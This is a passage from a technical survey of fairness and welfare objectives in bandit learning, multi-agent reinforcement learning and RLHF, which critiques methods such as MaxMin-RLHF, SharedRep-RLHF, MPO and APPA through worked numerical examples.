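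Zhang and colleagues prove that, for both the product and the geometric mean, no algorithm can make regret per round approach zero if rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round and the assistant sees only the results of the option it chose. If the assistant also sees what every other option would have given each user, learning is possible, with regret of order √(kT log T) however many users there are. A real assistant would have to ask users to judge answers they didn't receive, which they may not be willing to do often.

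### Nash regret: a different person in each round

*Nash regret* treats each round as a different person. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) introduce it in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* with the example of a clinical trial. Each patient receives one of several drugs, and doctors learn from the results. Maximising the average benefit may allow doctors to sacrifice early patients for later ones. Nash regret is the gap between the best drug's average benefit and the geometric mean of the patients' expected benefits. It measures fairness across rounds and doesn't address how to serve several users who share each choice.

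A common bandit method begins by trying every option once. If one drug is worthless, the patient who receives it is certain to get no benefit, and the geometric mean for the whole trial is 0. Barman and colleagues instead choose drugs at random at the start, so every patient's expected benefit is at least 1/k of the best drug's. In the simpler version of their algorithm, this phase covers about 101,000 patients in a trial with four drugs and a million patients. The algorithm then favours drugs with good results, adding an allowance for uncertainty that is smaller for drugs with low estimated benefit. Barman and colleagues prove that Nash regret is at most of order √(k log T / T), which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

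A patient who gets a worthless drug may take little comfort from having had a chance of a better one. In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Ghosh (2026) takes the geometric mean over the drugs that patients actually receive in a trial, then averages over possible trials. This is stricter than averaging first, and trying a drug with no benefit even once makes the geometric mean 0. Ghosh therefore assumes that every drug has a positive average benefit, and achieves essentially the same bound. He also gives a version that holds with high probability in a single trial, which matters because a trial happens only once. Both versions use each drug's average benefit, so one patient's bad reaction to a generally good drug does not lower the score.

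Nash regret also gives each patient very little protection when there are many patients. If 99 patients expect a benefit of 0.8 and one expects 0.01, the geometric mean is about 0.77. Among a million patients, one such case would have too small an effect to notice.

Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, describe each option by d features and assume that its expected reward is a linear function of them, so trying one option provides information about others. Their algorithm achieves Nash regret of order d/√T, whereas the best earlier bound grew with d^(5/4). With 100 features, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about three. The algorithm explores until its estimate of the best reward is large compared with its uncertainty, then switches to a standard method.

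They also give the first bounds in this setting for other power means. For p of 0 or more, the bound stays the same. For negative p, it is larger by a factor of d^(|p|/2) × max(1, |p|). With d = 100 features, this factor is 10 at p = −1 and 200 at p = −2, so the guarantee weakens as the objective approaches the minimum.

The table compares these bounds, with logarithms left out.

| Fair across | Objective | Average regret per round | Source |
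|---|---|---|---|
| N users who share each choice | Geometric mean of expected utilities | k^(2/N) / T^(1/N) | Zhang and colleagues |
| T rounds | Geometric mean of expected rewards | √(k/T) | Barman and colleagues |
| T rounds | Geometric mean within each run | √(k/T), if every option has some benefit | Ghosh |
| T rounds, options with d features | Geometric mean of expected rewards | d/√T | Sarkar and colleagues |

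The experimental evidence is more limited than the theory. Ghosh used simulations. Sarkar and colleagues built artificial bandit problems from two datasets of rated search results and found that their algorithms consistently outperformed the previous best method. Neither study tested an algorithm on people making live choices.

### Several agents learning together

Each user may have their own assistant, with all the assistants acting in the same environment. Treating them as a single decision-maker quickly becomes impractical, because five assistants with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the agents one after another, with each accounting for the changes the others have just made.

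All the agents maximise the same welfare function, which combines their expected totals. Its parameter α corresponds to 1 − p in the power means, so the function is the sum at α = 0, is Nash welfare at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α grows. In each update, an agent weights the benefit of an action to user i by 1/(ν + Vᵢ)^α, where Vᵢ is that user's current expected total and ν is a small positive constant. With α = 1 and ν close to 0, users at 5 and 2 have weights of about 1/5 and 1/2, the same weights the Nash solution implied for Ana and Ben. A larger ν brings the objective closer to the sum, as did the constant added to utilities earlier.

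Xu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, no update lowers welfare and the agents approach a Nash equilibrium. At that point, no single agent could raise welfare by changing its own policy, but a better joint policy may still exist. For example, if a shared project needs two assistants, neither can raise welfare by starting it alone, so they may never start it. The proof also assumes that every agent pursues the common objective, which an assistant loyal only to its own user would not do.

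They tested practical versions of the method in CleanUp and CommonHarvest, two simulated games in which agents can gain individually by neglecting or overusing a shared resource. They report fairer outcomes and a higher total reward than when the same training methods were applied to the sum of rewards. A fair policy cannot have a higher total than a policy that maximises the sum, so the agents trained on the sum must have failed to find the best policy. The result suggests that fair weights can help agents learn to cooperate, but it doesn't show how much fairness would reduce the total reward once the agents had learned well.

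## Learning each party's rewards from comparisons

The learning methods described so far receive every user's rewards as numbers. People find it hard to give such numbers for a language model's answers, such as 7.3 for one and 6.8 for another, but can more easily say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF starts with annotators comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, so that it tends to give preferred responses higher scores. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to the original model.

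To connect choices with scores, developers usually use the *Bradley-Terry model*. If a person's reward for response a is R(a), the probability that they choose a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 73%, and a difference of 2 to 88%. The fitted rewards are those that make the observed choices most likely.

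### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula contains only the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to all of Ben's rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine where the zero of his reward scale lies. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so we could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the probabilities.

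Comparisons do determine a scale, because doubling all the rewards turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. But this scale measures how consistently someone chooses. Suppose Ana chooses brief answers over detailed ones 73% of the time, and Ben chooses detailed ones 88% of the time. The fitted reward differences are 1 for her and 2 for him, so a model that maximises the sum gives detailed answers. Ben may care twice as much as Ana, or he may read more carefully. Treating the two scales as comparable assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. This resembles the proposal to count the steps a person can distinguish between two options, and Luce and Raiffa's objection applies to both. If Ben always chose detailed answers, the best-fitting difference would be infinite, and its size in practice would depend on the limit the developers set.

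Maximizing the sum of users' rewards requires a common scale but no zero point, and the fitted scale is questionable. Maximizing the product requires a zero point for each user, and maxmin requires both a zero point and a scale that match across users. A developer therefore can't use fitted rewards for the product or maxmin without adding something that the comparisons don't contain.

### One reward for everyone

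Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward model, this reward ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking favours responses that many people find acceptable, but it depends on which alternatives happen to be in the data.

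Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer response A to response B, so A gets the higher reward. We then add B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two responses. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B′, for an average of 70%. B now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

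Training can also make a model give a narrow majority's preferred response almost every time. In the standard method, an ideally trained model gives each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(βR), where R is the response's pooled reward and β controls how strongly training favors higher rewards. Suppose A and C are the only responses, 60% of people have rewards of 1 for A and 0 for C, and the rest have the reverse. The pooled reward for A is about 0.19 higher than for C. If the starting model gives each response half the time and β is 20, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

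Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue for learning each party's rewards separately. They illustrate the problem with pooling using an example in which half of the people rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pooled comparison splits evenly, so the fitted reward is the same for all three options and gives no basis for choosing the compromise, B. If each person's favourite is worth 1 to them, B is worth 1/2 and their last choice is worth 0, then maximising either the product or the minimum of the two groups' separate rewards selects B.

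But a coin flip between A and C gives each half of the population an expected utility of 1/2, the same as B. So does choosing among all three at random, which is what the pooled reward leads to. B is uniquely best only if we judge outcomes ex post or exclude lotteries, and Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies in this part of their work.

Raising B's value to 0.9 for everyone would make it better than any lottery between A and C. But people who choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts would then pick B over A about 59% of the time, so the pooled data would reveal the compromise. In this example, pooling hides B only when a coin flip between A and C would do just as well. The case for separate rewards seems stronger when groups differ in size, as in the 60% example, because a single reward doesn't record who loses.

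### Keeping the parties separate

Zhong and colleagues revised their method substantially in 2026. It starts with n comparisons from each of M parties, with every comparison labelled to show which party made it, and proceeds in four steps.

1. Fit each party's rewards. A party's reward for a response is a weighted sum of d known features, which could come from a pretrained model. Few parties will supply enough comparisons to learn d separate weights, so the method assumes that every party's weights combine the same r patterns, with r much smaller than d. For 24 parties, 24 features and three patterns, this reduces the numbers to learn from 576 to 144.

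2. Build a *confidence set*, which contains all the weights close enough to the best fit. The method makes the set large enough to include the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.

3. Score each policy pessimistically, using the lowest welfare that any weights in the set would give it. Welfare can be Nash social welfare, the average or the minimum of the parties' expected rewards.

4. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic score.

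Pessimism protects against choosing responses that look good only because there is little data about them. Suppose one policy has an estimated welfare of 3, but its true welfare could be as low as 1. Another has an estimated welfare of 2.5, and its true welfare is at least 2. The method chooses the second policy because its lower bound is higher.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the welfare gap between the chosen policy and the best one is at most

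C* √[(r² + d r² (log d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The same rate holds for all three objectives. Four times as many comparisons per party halve the bound. Additional parties shrink the middle term, because they share the work of learning the common patterns, but each party still has to provide enough comparisons to show how it combines them. C* measures how well the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give. If annotators rarely saw responses of that kind, C* is large and the guarantee means little.

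In a simulation with three prompts and nine possible responses to each, the 24 parties formed three clusters with different preferences, and half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. The method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party alone did. A pooled reward model stayed well short of the best Nash welfare however much data it had, even when every party had equal total weight, so unequal amounts of data were not the main problem. Zhong and colleagues built the shared patterns into the simulated parties, so the simulation doesn't show whether real people's preferences follow so few patterns.

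### The constant C₀

The product needs a zero point for each party's reward, so the 2024 version of the paper used the reward of that party's worst response to the prompt. This has the weakness of any worst-case baseline. It also requires more data, because the comparisons must cover each party's worst responses as well as the best policy's responses.

The 2026 version adds a constant, C₀, to the rewards instead. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the value of C₀ can change which policy the method chooses. In the example where Ana and Ben divided a week, adding 5 to both utilities raised her share from 50% to 87.5%. This dependence on C₀ seems a more serious limitation than anything in the error bound, because more comparisons bring the policy closer to the best one for a given C₀ but provide no evidence about what C₀ should be.

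Adding a constant C₀ also removes the product's protection against differences in scale, which may be a developer's reason for using it. With a constant of 5, doubling Ben's utilities before adding it reduces Ana's share from 87.5% to about 56%. If the utilities were learned rewards, Ben's could double merely because he chose more consistently.

### Other ways to set the zero and the scale

A developer could apply the 0-to-1 convention to whole policies, so that each party's worst policy has a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes this normalisation, which removes any arbitrary constant or multiplier. But the normalised values depend on the worst thing the model could do. Suppose Ana's rewards for three responses are 10, 8 and 0, which become 1, 0.8 and 0. If the model can also give a response worth −90 to her, the first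 two become 1 and 0.98. Her preference between them now counts for a tenth as much, even though nobody would choose the new response.

Zhong and colleagues mention another option, which is to measure each party's gain over what a reference policy would achieve. C₀ appears in both rewards, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Maximising the product of the gains gives the Nash bargaining solution with the reference policy as the disagreement point, and the scale of each party's rewards doesn't affect which policy is chosen. Maxmin applied to the gains would still need a common scale. The data have to include enough comparisons with the reference policy's responses, and developers still have to defend that policy as a starting point.

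Alamdari and colleagues aggregate people's rankings of policies rather than their reward levels. There are too many policies to list, so they use the set of feasible visit frequencies described in the previous section. A policy's rank for Ana is the fraction of that set's volume taken up by policies she likes less. Rescaling her rewards or adding a constant doesn't change her ordering, so it doesn't change any rank.

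Several voting rules can then be applied to these ranks. The Borda rule adds up everyone's ranks. The *proportional veto core* lets any x% of the people veto x% of the policies. *Quantile fairness* means choosing a policy that gives everyone as high a rank as possible, and Alamdari and colleagues found it especially appealing in their experiments. They also developed an efficient algorithm for it, whereas the Borda rule is computationally hard and needs more general optimisation software.

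When Ana, Ben and Cem divide a week, maximizing the lowest rank gives each of them a third. Each prefers this division to five-ninths of all possible divisions. Cem no longer gets 97% of the week for being hard to please, because the rule doesn't depend on how much he benefits.

However, volumes depend on how the designer describes the options. Suppose the assistant divides the week between Ana and Ben, but the designer lists two equally good ways of helping Ana and only one of helping Ben. More of the policies in the set now favour Ana, so a given share of the week ranks lower for her. Equalising the ranks gives her about 71% of the week instead of half. Paraphrases affect pooled rewards in a similar way, and the problem would be hard to avoid in a language model that can express the same answer in thousands of ways.

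### Nash learning from human feedback is something else

Some preferences don't fit any reward function, such as those of a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Halpern and colleagues discuss a method called *Nash learning from human feedback*, which works directly with the probabilities that people prefer one response to another. It treats training as a game between two policies, each scored by how often people prefer its responses to the other's, and looks for a Nash equilibrium. The name refers to this equilibrium, not to Nash bargaining or Nash social welfare.

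The two ideas can lead to very different results. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer C, a policy that always gives A wins 60% of its contests against C, so always giving A is the equilibrium and the minority gets nothing. Maximising Nash social welfare over lotteries would give A 60% of the time and C 40%, as in the shared radio example. Zhong and colleagues use the same kind of equilibrium, which they call a *von Neumann winner*, for preferences that no reward function fits. They weight the parties' preferences equally, so a party doesn't gain influence by supplying more comparisons, but a minority of parties can still lose every contest.

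### Rewards for misreporting

All of these methods assume that people choose honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows why they may not. Suppose responses have two features, and Ana cares only about the first and Ben only about the second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both choose honestly, maximising the sum of their rewards selects a, which is worth 1/2 to each.

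Ana can do better by pretending to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first. Response a then appears to be worth 0 to her, so its apparent total falls to 1/2, while the total for b is still 3/4. The model gives response b, which raises Ana's true utility to 3/4 and lowers Ben's to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this kind of manipulation works against both the sum-maximising version of Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic method and MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for the worst-served group. In the worst case, one person can reduce average welfare almost to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about, even when a nearly ideal policy is available.

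With k people, any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. This is a worst-case result, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by making an extra assumption about what policies can do.

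The method takes the median of people's weights for each feature. If a third person shares Ben's preferences, the weights on the second feature are 0, 1 and 1, and the median is 1. It remains 1 whether Ana reports −1 or −100. Because the method estimates weights from limited data, Ana may still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per person.

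The extra assumption is that a policy can vary each feature independently, so that a model could, for example, become more cautious without becoming less brief. The median can also ignore a large minority. If 51 people give a feature a weight of 0 and 49 give it a weight of 1, the median is 0 although the average is 0.49. Using the median can guarantee high average welfare only when the median is close to the average, and it would be a poor trade for a designer worried about the worst-off users.

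Measuring gains from a reference policy creates a different incentive. Under the Nash bargaining solution, Ben benefits from a high disagreement utility, so he has reason to exaggerate how much he likes the reference model's answers. A paid annotator who will never use the model has little reason to exaggerate, but housemates who train their own assistant have a much clearer one, and they may discover the trick by accident.

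### Whose comparisons to collect

Before fitting rewards, developers decide whose comparisons to pay for. They can cut the cost by having a language model predict people's choices from their profiles, but the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a welfare function to decide which predictions to replace with real answers.

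They define a person's utility as 1 minus the average squared error in that person's labels, counting a real answer as having no error. These utilities have a meaningful zero and a common unit, which learned rewards lack. But they measure how accurately the training data represent a person's preferences, and someone whose preferences are represented perfectly can still lose when the model has to choose between conflicting preferences.

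Their welfare function adds up wᵢ(Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ, where Uᵢ is person i's utility, wᵢ is a weight and ρ has the same role as p in the power means. The method repeatedly selects the comparison expected to raise welfare most. A lower ρ directs more questions to people whose preferences the data represent badly, and a higher weight favours people the developer has chosen to prioritise. The constant ε reduces the priority given to badly represented people. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the values in the main experiments, an improvement for someone with a utility of 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as the same improvement for someone with a utility of 0.90, compared with about 2.5 times without the constant.

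The true answers aren't known in advance, so the method estimates the errors by comparing one model's predictions with those of three others. This probably works well when the models disagree. If they all make the same error about a person, the method will underestimate how much it could learn by asking.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on collections of synthetic personas, with real answers for 20% of the comparisons. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas and lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised that group's utility by about 4 percentage points, while the overall average fell by at most 0.2 points. Lowering ρ without the extra weight raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points.

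They then trained language models on the resulting data. With the extra weight and the lower ρ, the method recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that real answers to every comparison would have brought, while the strongest alternative they tested in these experiments recovered 50–59%. The choice of welfare function mattered much less. In the two collections where they varied it, each measure of how well the trained model predicted the original personas' preferences changed by at most 0.13 points across four settings, while the method beat random selection of comparisons by at least 0.37 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding predictions that are likely to be wrong, whoever they concern. Thirteen human raters also ranked some of the trained models' answers and preferred the method's to those from random selection, but they judged how well each answer suited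 a described persona, not themselves.

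## Training language models for the worst-served group

A developer with a separate reward model for each group still has to decide how to train one language model on all of them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training the language model at each step for whichever group it currently serves worst. Several later methods build on this one and try to fix its weaknesses.

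### What pooling does to a small group

Chakraborty and colleagues first ask how badly a single pooled reward model serves a small group with unusual preferences. With unlimited data, the pooled model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from a majority that chooses brief answers 80% of the time, and 10% come from a minority that chooses them 30% of the time. The pooled model then predicts that people choose brief answers 75% of the time, which is 5 percentage points too low for the majority and 45 too high for the minority.

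Their first bound generalises this example. Let φ be the parameters of the pooled reward model and φᵤ the parameters that fit group u. If rewards are a linear function of known features, then

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / 4D,

where ηᵤ is the group's share of the comparisons and D is an upper limit on the size of the features. The number ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between the choice probabilities of group u and some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any group except u. With only two groups, ε is simply the distance between them.

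The *alignment gap* for a group is the difference between what the group would get from a language model trained for it alone and what it gets from the model trained on the pooled reward. Chakraborty and colleagues also claim that this gap is at least a constant times ε(1 − ηᵤ). The proof seems to contain a slip, because it needs the square of the first bound but leaves ε(1 − ηᵤ) unsquared, and squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller. The constant is also tiny for a language model, since it is proportional to the smallest probability the model gives to any response.

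If two groups' ideal models differ, any single model, including one trained by maxmin, has a gap for at least one of them. This makes the paper's "impossibility result" less useful than its finding that the first bound grows as a group's share of the data shrinks.

### Finding the groups and serving the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF can learn the groups from the data, provided the data show who made each comparison. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a rough reward model for each. The method then alternates between two operations, in a version of a standard procedure called *expectation-maximisation*:

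1. It assigns each person to the reward model that makes their choices most probable. If one model gives Ana's three recorded choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their product is 0.336. If the other gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the product is 0.14, so Ana joins the first group.
2. It refits each reward model to the choices of the people now assigned to it.

Training of the language model begins once the assignments settle. Before each update, the method estimates every group's average reward from the model's current answers and picks the group with the lowest. The update then raises that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The chosen group can change from one update to the next. Learned rewards have an arbitrary zero and a questionable scale, so the group with the lowest average reward may not be the worst off.

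In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the test showed more about whether each method accounted for the minority's preference than about how it would resolve a conflict.

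In their main experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and simulated the users with GPT-4. They built three datasets, each with two opposed groups of 40 users. In P1, one group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. In P2, one group wanted concise answers and the other very informative ones. In P3, one wanted friendly, funny answers and the other unfriendly ones. The clustering put every user in the right group by the fourth round, but this was a fairly easy test because all the users in a group followed the same instruction.

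On P1, the pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were equal in size. At a ratio of 2:1, its accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority, and at 10:1 it was 72% and 42%. An accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing, so training on this reward would tend to push the language model away from what the minority wants.

### How much balanced data explains

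The table gives the percentage of contests each trained model won against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The second group in each dataset was the minority when the ratio was 10:1.

| Group | Pooled reward, 10:1 | Pooled reward, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, school-level answers | 55.1 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| P1, PhD-level answers | 45.1 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| P2, concise answers | 54.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
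| P2, informative answers | 46.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| P3, friendly answers | 56.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| P3, unfriendly answers | 45.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF improved the minority's result by 10 to 15 percentage points compared with pooling at 10:1. But its reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so pooling at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Balancing the data accounts for about 46% of the minority's improvement on P1, 80% on P2 and 72% on P3. The maxmin objective and the separate reward models together account for the remaining 8 points on P1, 2 on P2 and 3 on P3.

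These remaining differences are uncertain because the evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF beat balanced pooling in all six rows, which is mildly encouraging, although the rows are not independent tests.

A developer who knows the groups could therefore get much of the benefit by giving each group's comparisons equal total weight. Equal weighting may not always be enough, and it wasn't in the simulation by Zhong and colleagues.

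It isn't clear why a pupil and a PhD student, as in the P1 groups, should get the same answer. *Personalised* training adapts a model to each user, so an assistant that can tell who is asking may not need a compromise. Maxmin is more relevant when the assistant doesn't know who is asking, or when it produces one thing that everybody has to share, such as a summary for a whole team.

### Worst-served groups with little data

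MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group, so a group that supplies few comparisons gets an unreliable one. Giving that group priority helps little if its reward model misrepresents its preferences. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell as its share of the data did. The minority needed about 20% of the data to come near parity with the majority.

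Their remedy assumes that each group's reward is a weighted mixture of the same K traits, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It learns the traits from everyone's comparisons and each group's weights from that group's own comparisons. The traits resemble the shared patterns in Zhong and colleagues' method, but this remedy aims to maximise the lowest group reward, and the developer must know in advance which group each person belongs to.

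Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for each group that shrinks as the total number of comparisons across all groups grows. This bound seems too strong, because if a group supplied no comparisons, the other groups' data could reveal the shared traits but not how this group weights them. The bound proved by Zhong and colleagues is more plausible because it requires enough comparisons from every party.

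They also estimate how much extra data it takes to identify the worst-off group. The amount grows with the inverse fourth power of a gap between the groups, so halving the gap multiplies it by about 16. The gap is the difference in how random each group's ideal language model would be, and the proof relies on the claim that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal model is most random. That claim cannot be true in general, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal model.

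The experiments give better support for the method. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In a test with school mathematics problems, both groups gave correct answers a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority to detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score (higher is better).

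| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: SharedRep-RLHF | Maths: MaxMin-RLHF | Maths: SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For comparison, maxmin training on the groups' true rewards gave the minority scores of 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. With 1% of the review data, sharing traits closed a little under half of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and this ideal. It also raised the majority's score from 0.445 to 0.693.

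In the mathematics test, the advantage reversed once the minority supplied 15% of the data. This may be because a group with enough data of its own has less need to borrow from others, and the assumption of shared traits may start to hurt performance. But that doesn't explain why MaxMin-RLHF scored lower at 5% than at 1%, or why SharedRep-RLHF did slightly worse at 20% than at 1%. Chance differences between training runs may be as large as some of the effects in the table.

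A third test used dialogues in which the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. The majority was the worse-off group. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's improvement, but SharedRep-RLHF did worse by the maxmin standard that both methods use, because the lowest score fell. A method designed to help small groups may miss its stated objective when the worst-served group is the majority.

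### Mixing models that are already trained

Maxmin training takes a lot of computation, partly because reinforcement learning on a large model is slow and often unstable. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) avoids a further round of reinforcement learning by combining language models that developers have already trained for one objective each.

Their method uses the formula given earlier for an ideally trained model. A response's reward appears there in an exponent, so multiplying two models' probabilities adds their rewards. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a model trained from the same starting point, with the same penalty for moving away from it. The model that maximises λ times Ana's reward plus 1 − λ times Ben's, minus the penalty, gives response y a probability proportional to

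π_Ana(y)^λ × π_Ben(y)^(1 − λ),

where π_Ana(y) and π_Ben(y) are the probabilities of y under their own models.

For example, suppose Ana's model gives a brief answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10%, while Ben's gives a brief answer 20% of the time and a detailed one 80%. With equal weights, the products are √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.424 for brief answers and √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.283 for detailed ones. Dividing each by their sum gives a mixed model that answers briefly 60% of the time. A response that either model almost never gives will also be rare in the mixture, unless that model's weight is close to zero.

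For maxmin, the adversary described in earlier sections chooses the weights. Here it minimises the average logarithm of the total of the products, which was 0.707 in the example. Software can estimate how that total changes by sampling responses from the starting model, then adjust the weights step by step. For Ana and Ben, the final weights are about 0.48 and 0.52, and the mixed model answers briefly 58% of the time.

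This formula multiplies probabilities of responses, so it differs from Nash social welfare, which multiplies users' utilities. For any fixed weights, the result maximises a weighted sum of rewards.

Wang and colleagues also deal with the arbitrary zero of learned rewards. They point out that if one reward is lower than the others for every response, maxmin will depend largely on that reward. Before taking the minimum, they therefore subtract from each reward an amount equal to the highest score any model could achieve on it, after the penalty. Each objective then scores 0 under its own model and less than 0 under any other. Maximising the lowest of these scores is the same as minimising the largest shortfall, so the method is a form of minimax regret. It removes any constant added to a reward but doesn't fix the scale, so doubling Ben's rewards before training his model would still change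 the mixture.

The main test combined three versions of Qwen 2.5-7B, one trained to be helpful, one to be harmless and one to be humorous. Wang and colleagues compared their mixture with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the three models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those of the starting model. The figures below are each model's lowest win rate across the three qualities.

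| Penalty for leaving the starting model | Reward Soups | MaxMin-RLHF | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.1) | 44.8% | 44.6% | 46.3% |
| Strong (0.5) | 50.0% | 46.1% | 53.1% |

MPO had the highest minimum in both cases. But with the weak penalty, its answers lost to the starting model's on helpfulness more often than they beat them. Minimax regret permits this, as it did in the income experiment by Han and colleagues, because it compares each objective's result with the best possible for that objective, not with the starting model's result. The Nash bargaining solution with the starting model as the disagreement point would rule out such a loss, at least if the developer could calculate it exactly.

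The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is also somewhat uneven, because that method used three reward models from other developers, while MPO used models trained directly on parts of the preference data. The three objectives were qualities of an answer, not groups of people. Under the weak penalty, the humorous model's weight settled close to zero because the harmless model scored well on humour. That is an efficient way to balance qualities, but people whose model received no weight might be less satisfied with it, even if another group's model suited them.

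Mixing also requires the system to keep every model in memory, which is manageable for three objectives but probably not for fifty groups. Adding an objective means finding the weights again.

### Replacing the minimum with adaptive weights

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) object to training on the minimum alone because each update ignores what the other groups' rewards could contribute. They also argue that learning may stall once the worst-off group improves. For instance, if helping one group harms another, the two can alternate as the worst-off group, with each update partly undoing the previous one.

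In their method, each group keeps its preference data private and sends only its scores for the model's answers. The server records a running average of each group's score, made up of 80% of the old average and 20% of the latest result. If this average is h for some group, that group's weight is proportional to

exp((1 − h) / 0.1).

Scores run from 0 to 1. If two groups have averages of 0.7 and 0.8, their weights are about 73% and 27%. The server then combines the scores with a formula that slightly increases the difference, so a small improvement for the first group counts about 3.7 times as much as the same improvement for the second. Once scores differ across groups by less than about 10% of their average, the server switches to a plain average.

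With these numbers, the method stays close to maxmin. Nash social welfare would value an improvement for the first group only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, times as much as one for the second. A power mean would need a p of about −9 to give a ratio of 3.7. APPA therefore gives strong priority to the worst-off but never completely ignores anyone else.

Srewa and colleagues tested it on two collections of survey questions, one with countries as the groups and the other with US demographic categories. They trained three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. One task was to predict how a group's answers were distributed, and the other was to rank the possible answers by popularity.

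On the international survey, APPA had the highest average score and the highest score for the worst-served group in both tasks, for all three models. In the distribution task, its average scores ranged from 0.824 to 0.861, and its scores for the worst-served group ranged from 0.809 to 0.843. Across all tests, it improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with training on the average.

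The US results were more mixed. With the smallest model, training on the minimum gave a higher average than APPA in the distribution task (0.823 against 0.780). In the ranking task with Llama-3.2-3B, it gave the worst-served group a slightly higher score than APPA did (0.294 against 0.285), but the average was lower (0.434 against 0.499).

If training on the minimum fully succeeded, no other method could achieve a higher minimum. APPA often achieved a higher one, so the hard minimum must have been difficult to optimise in those cases, though the results do not establish that stalling was the cause. This difficulty is a good practical reason to use smoother weights, but it is not evidence against giving priority to the worst-off.

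### Who counts as a group

All of these methods apply their fairness rule to groups and some kind of average within each group, so the choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of rule.

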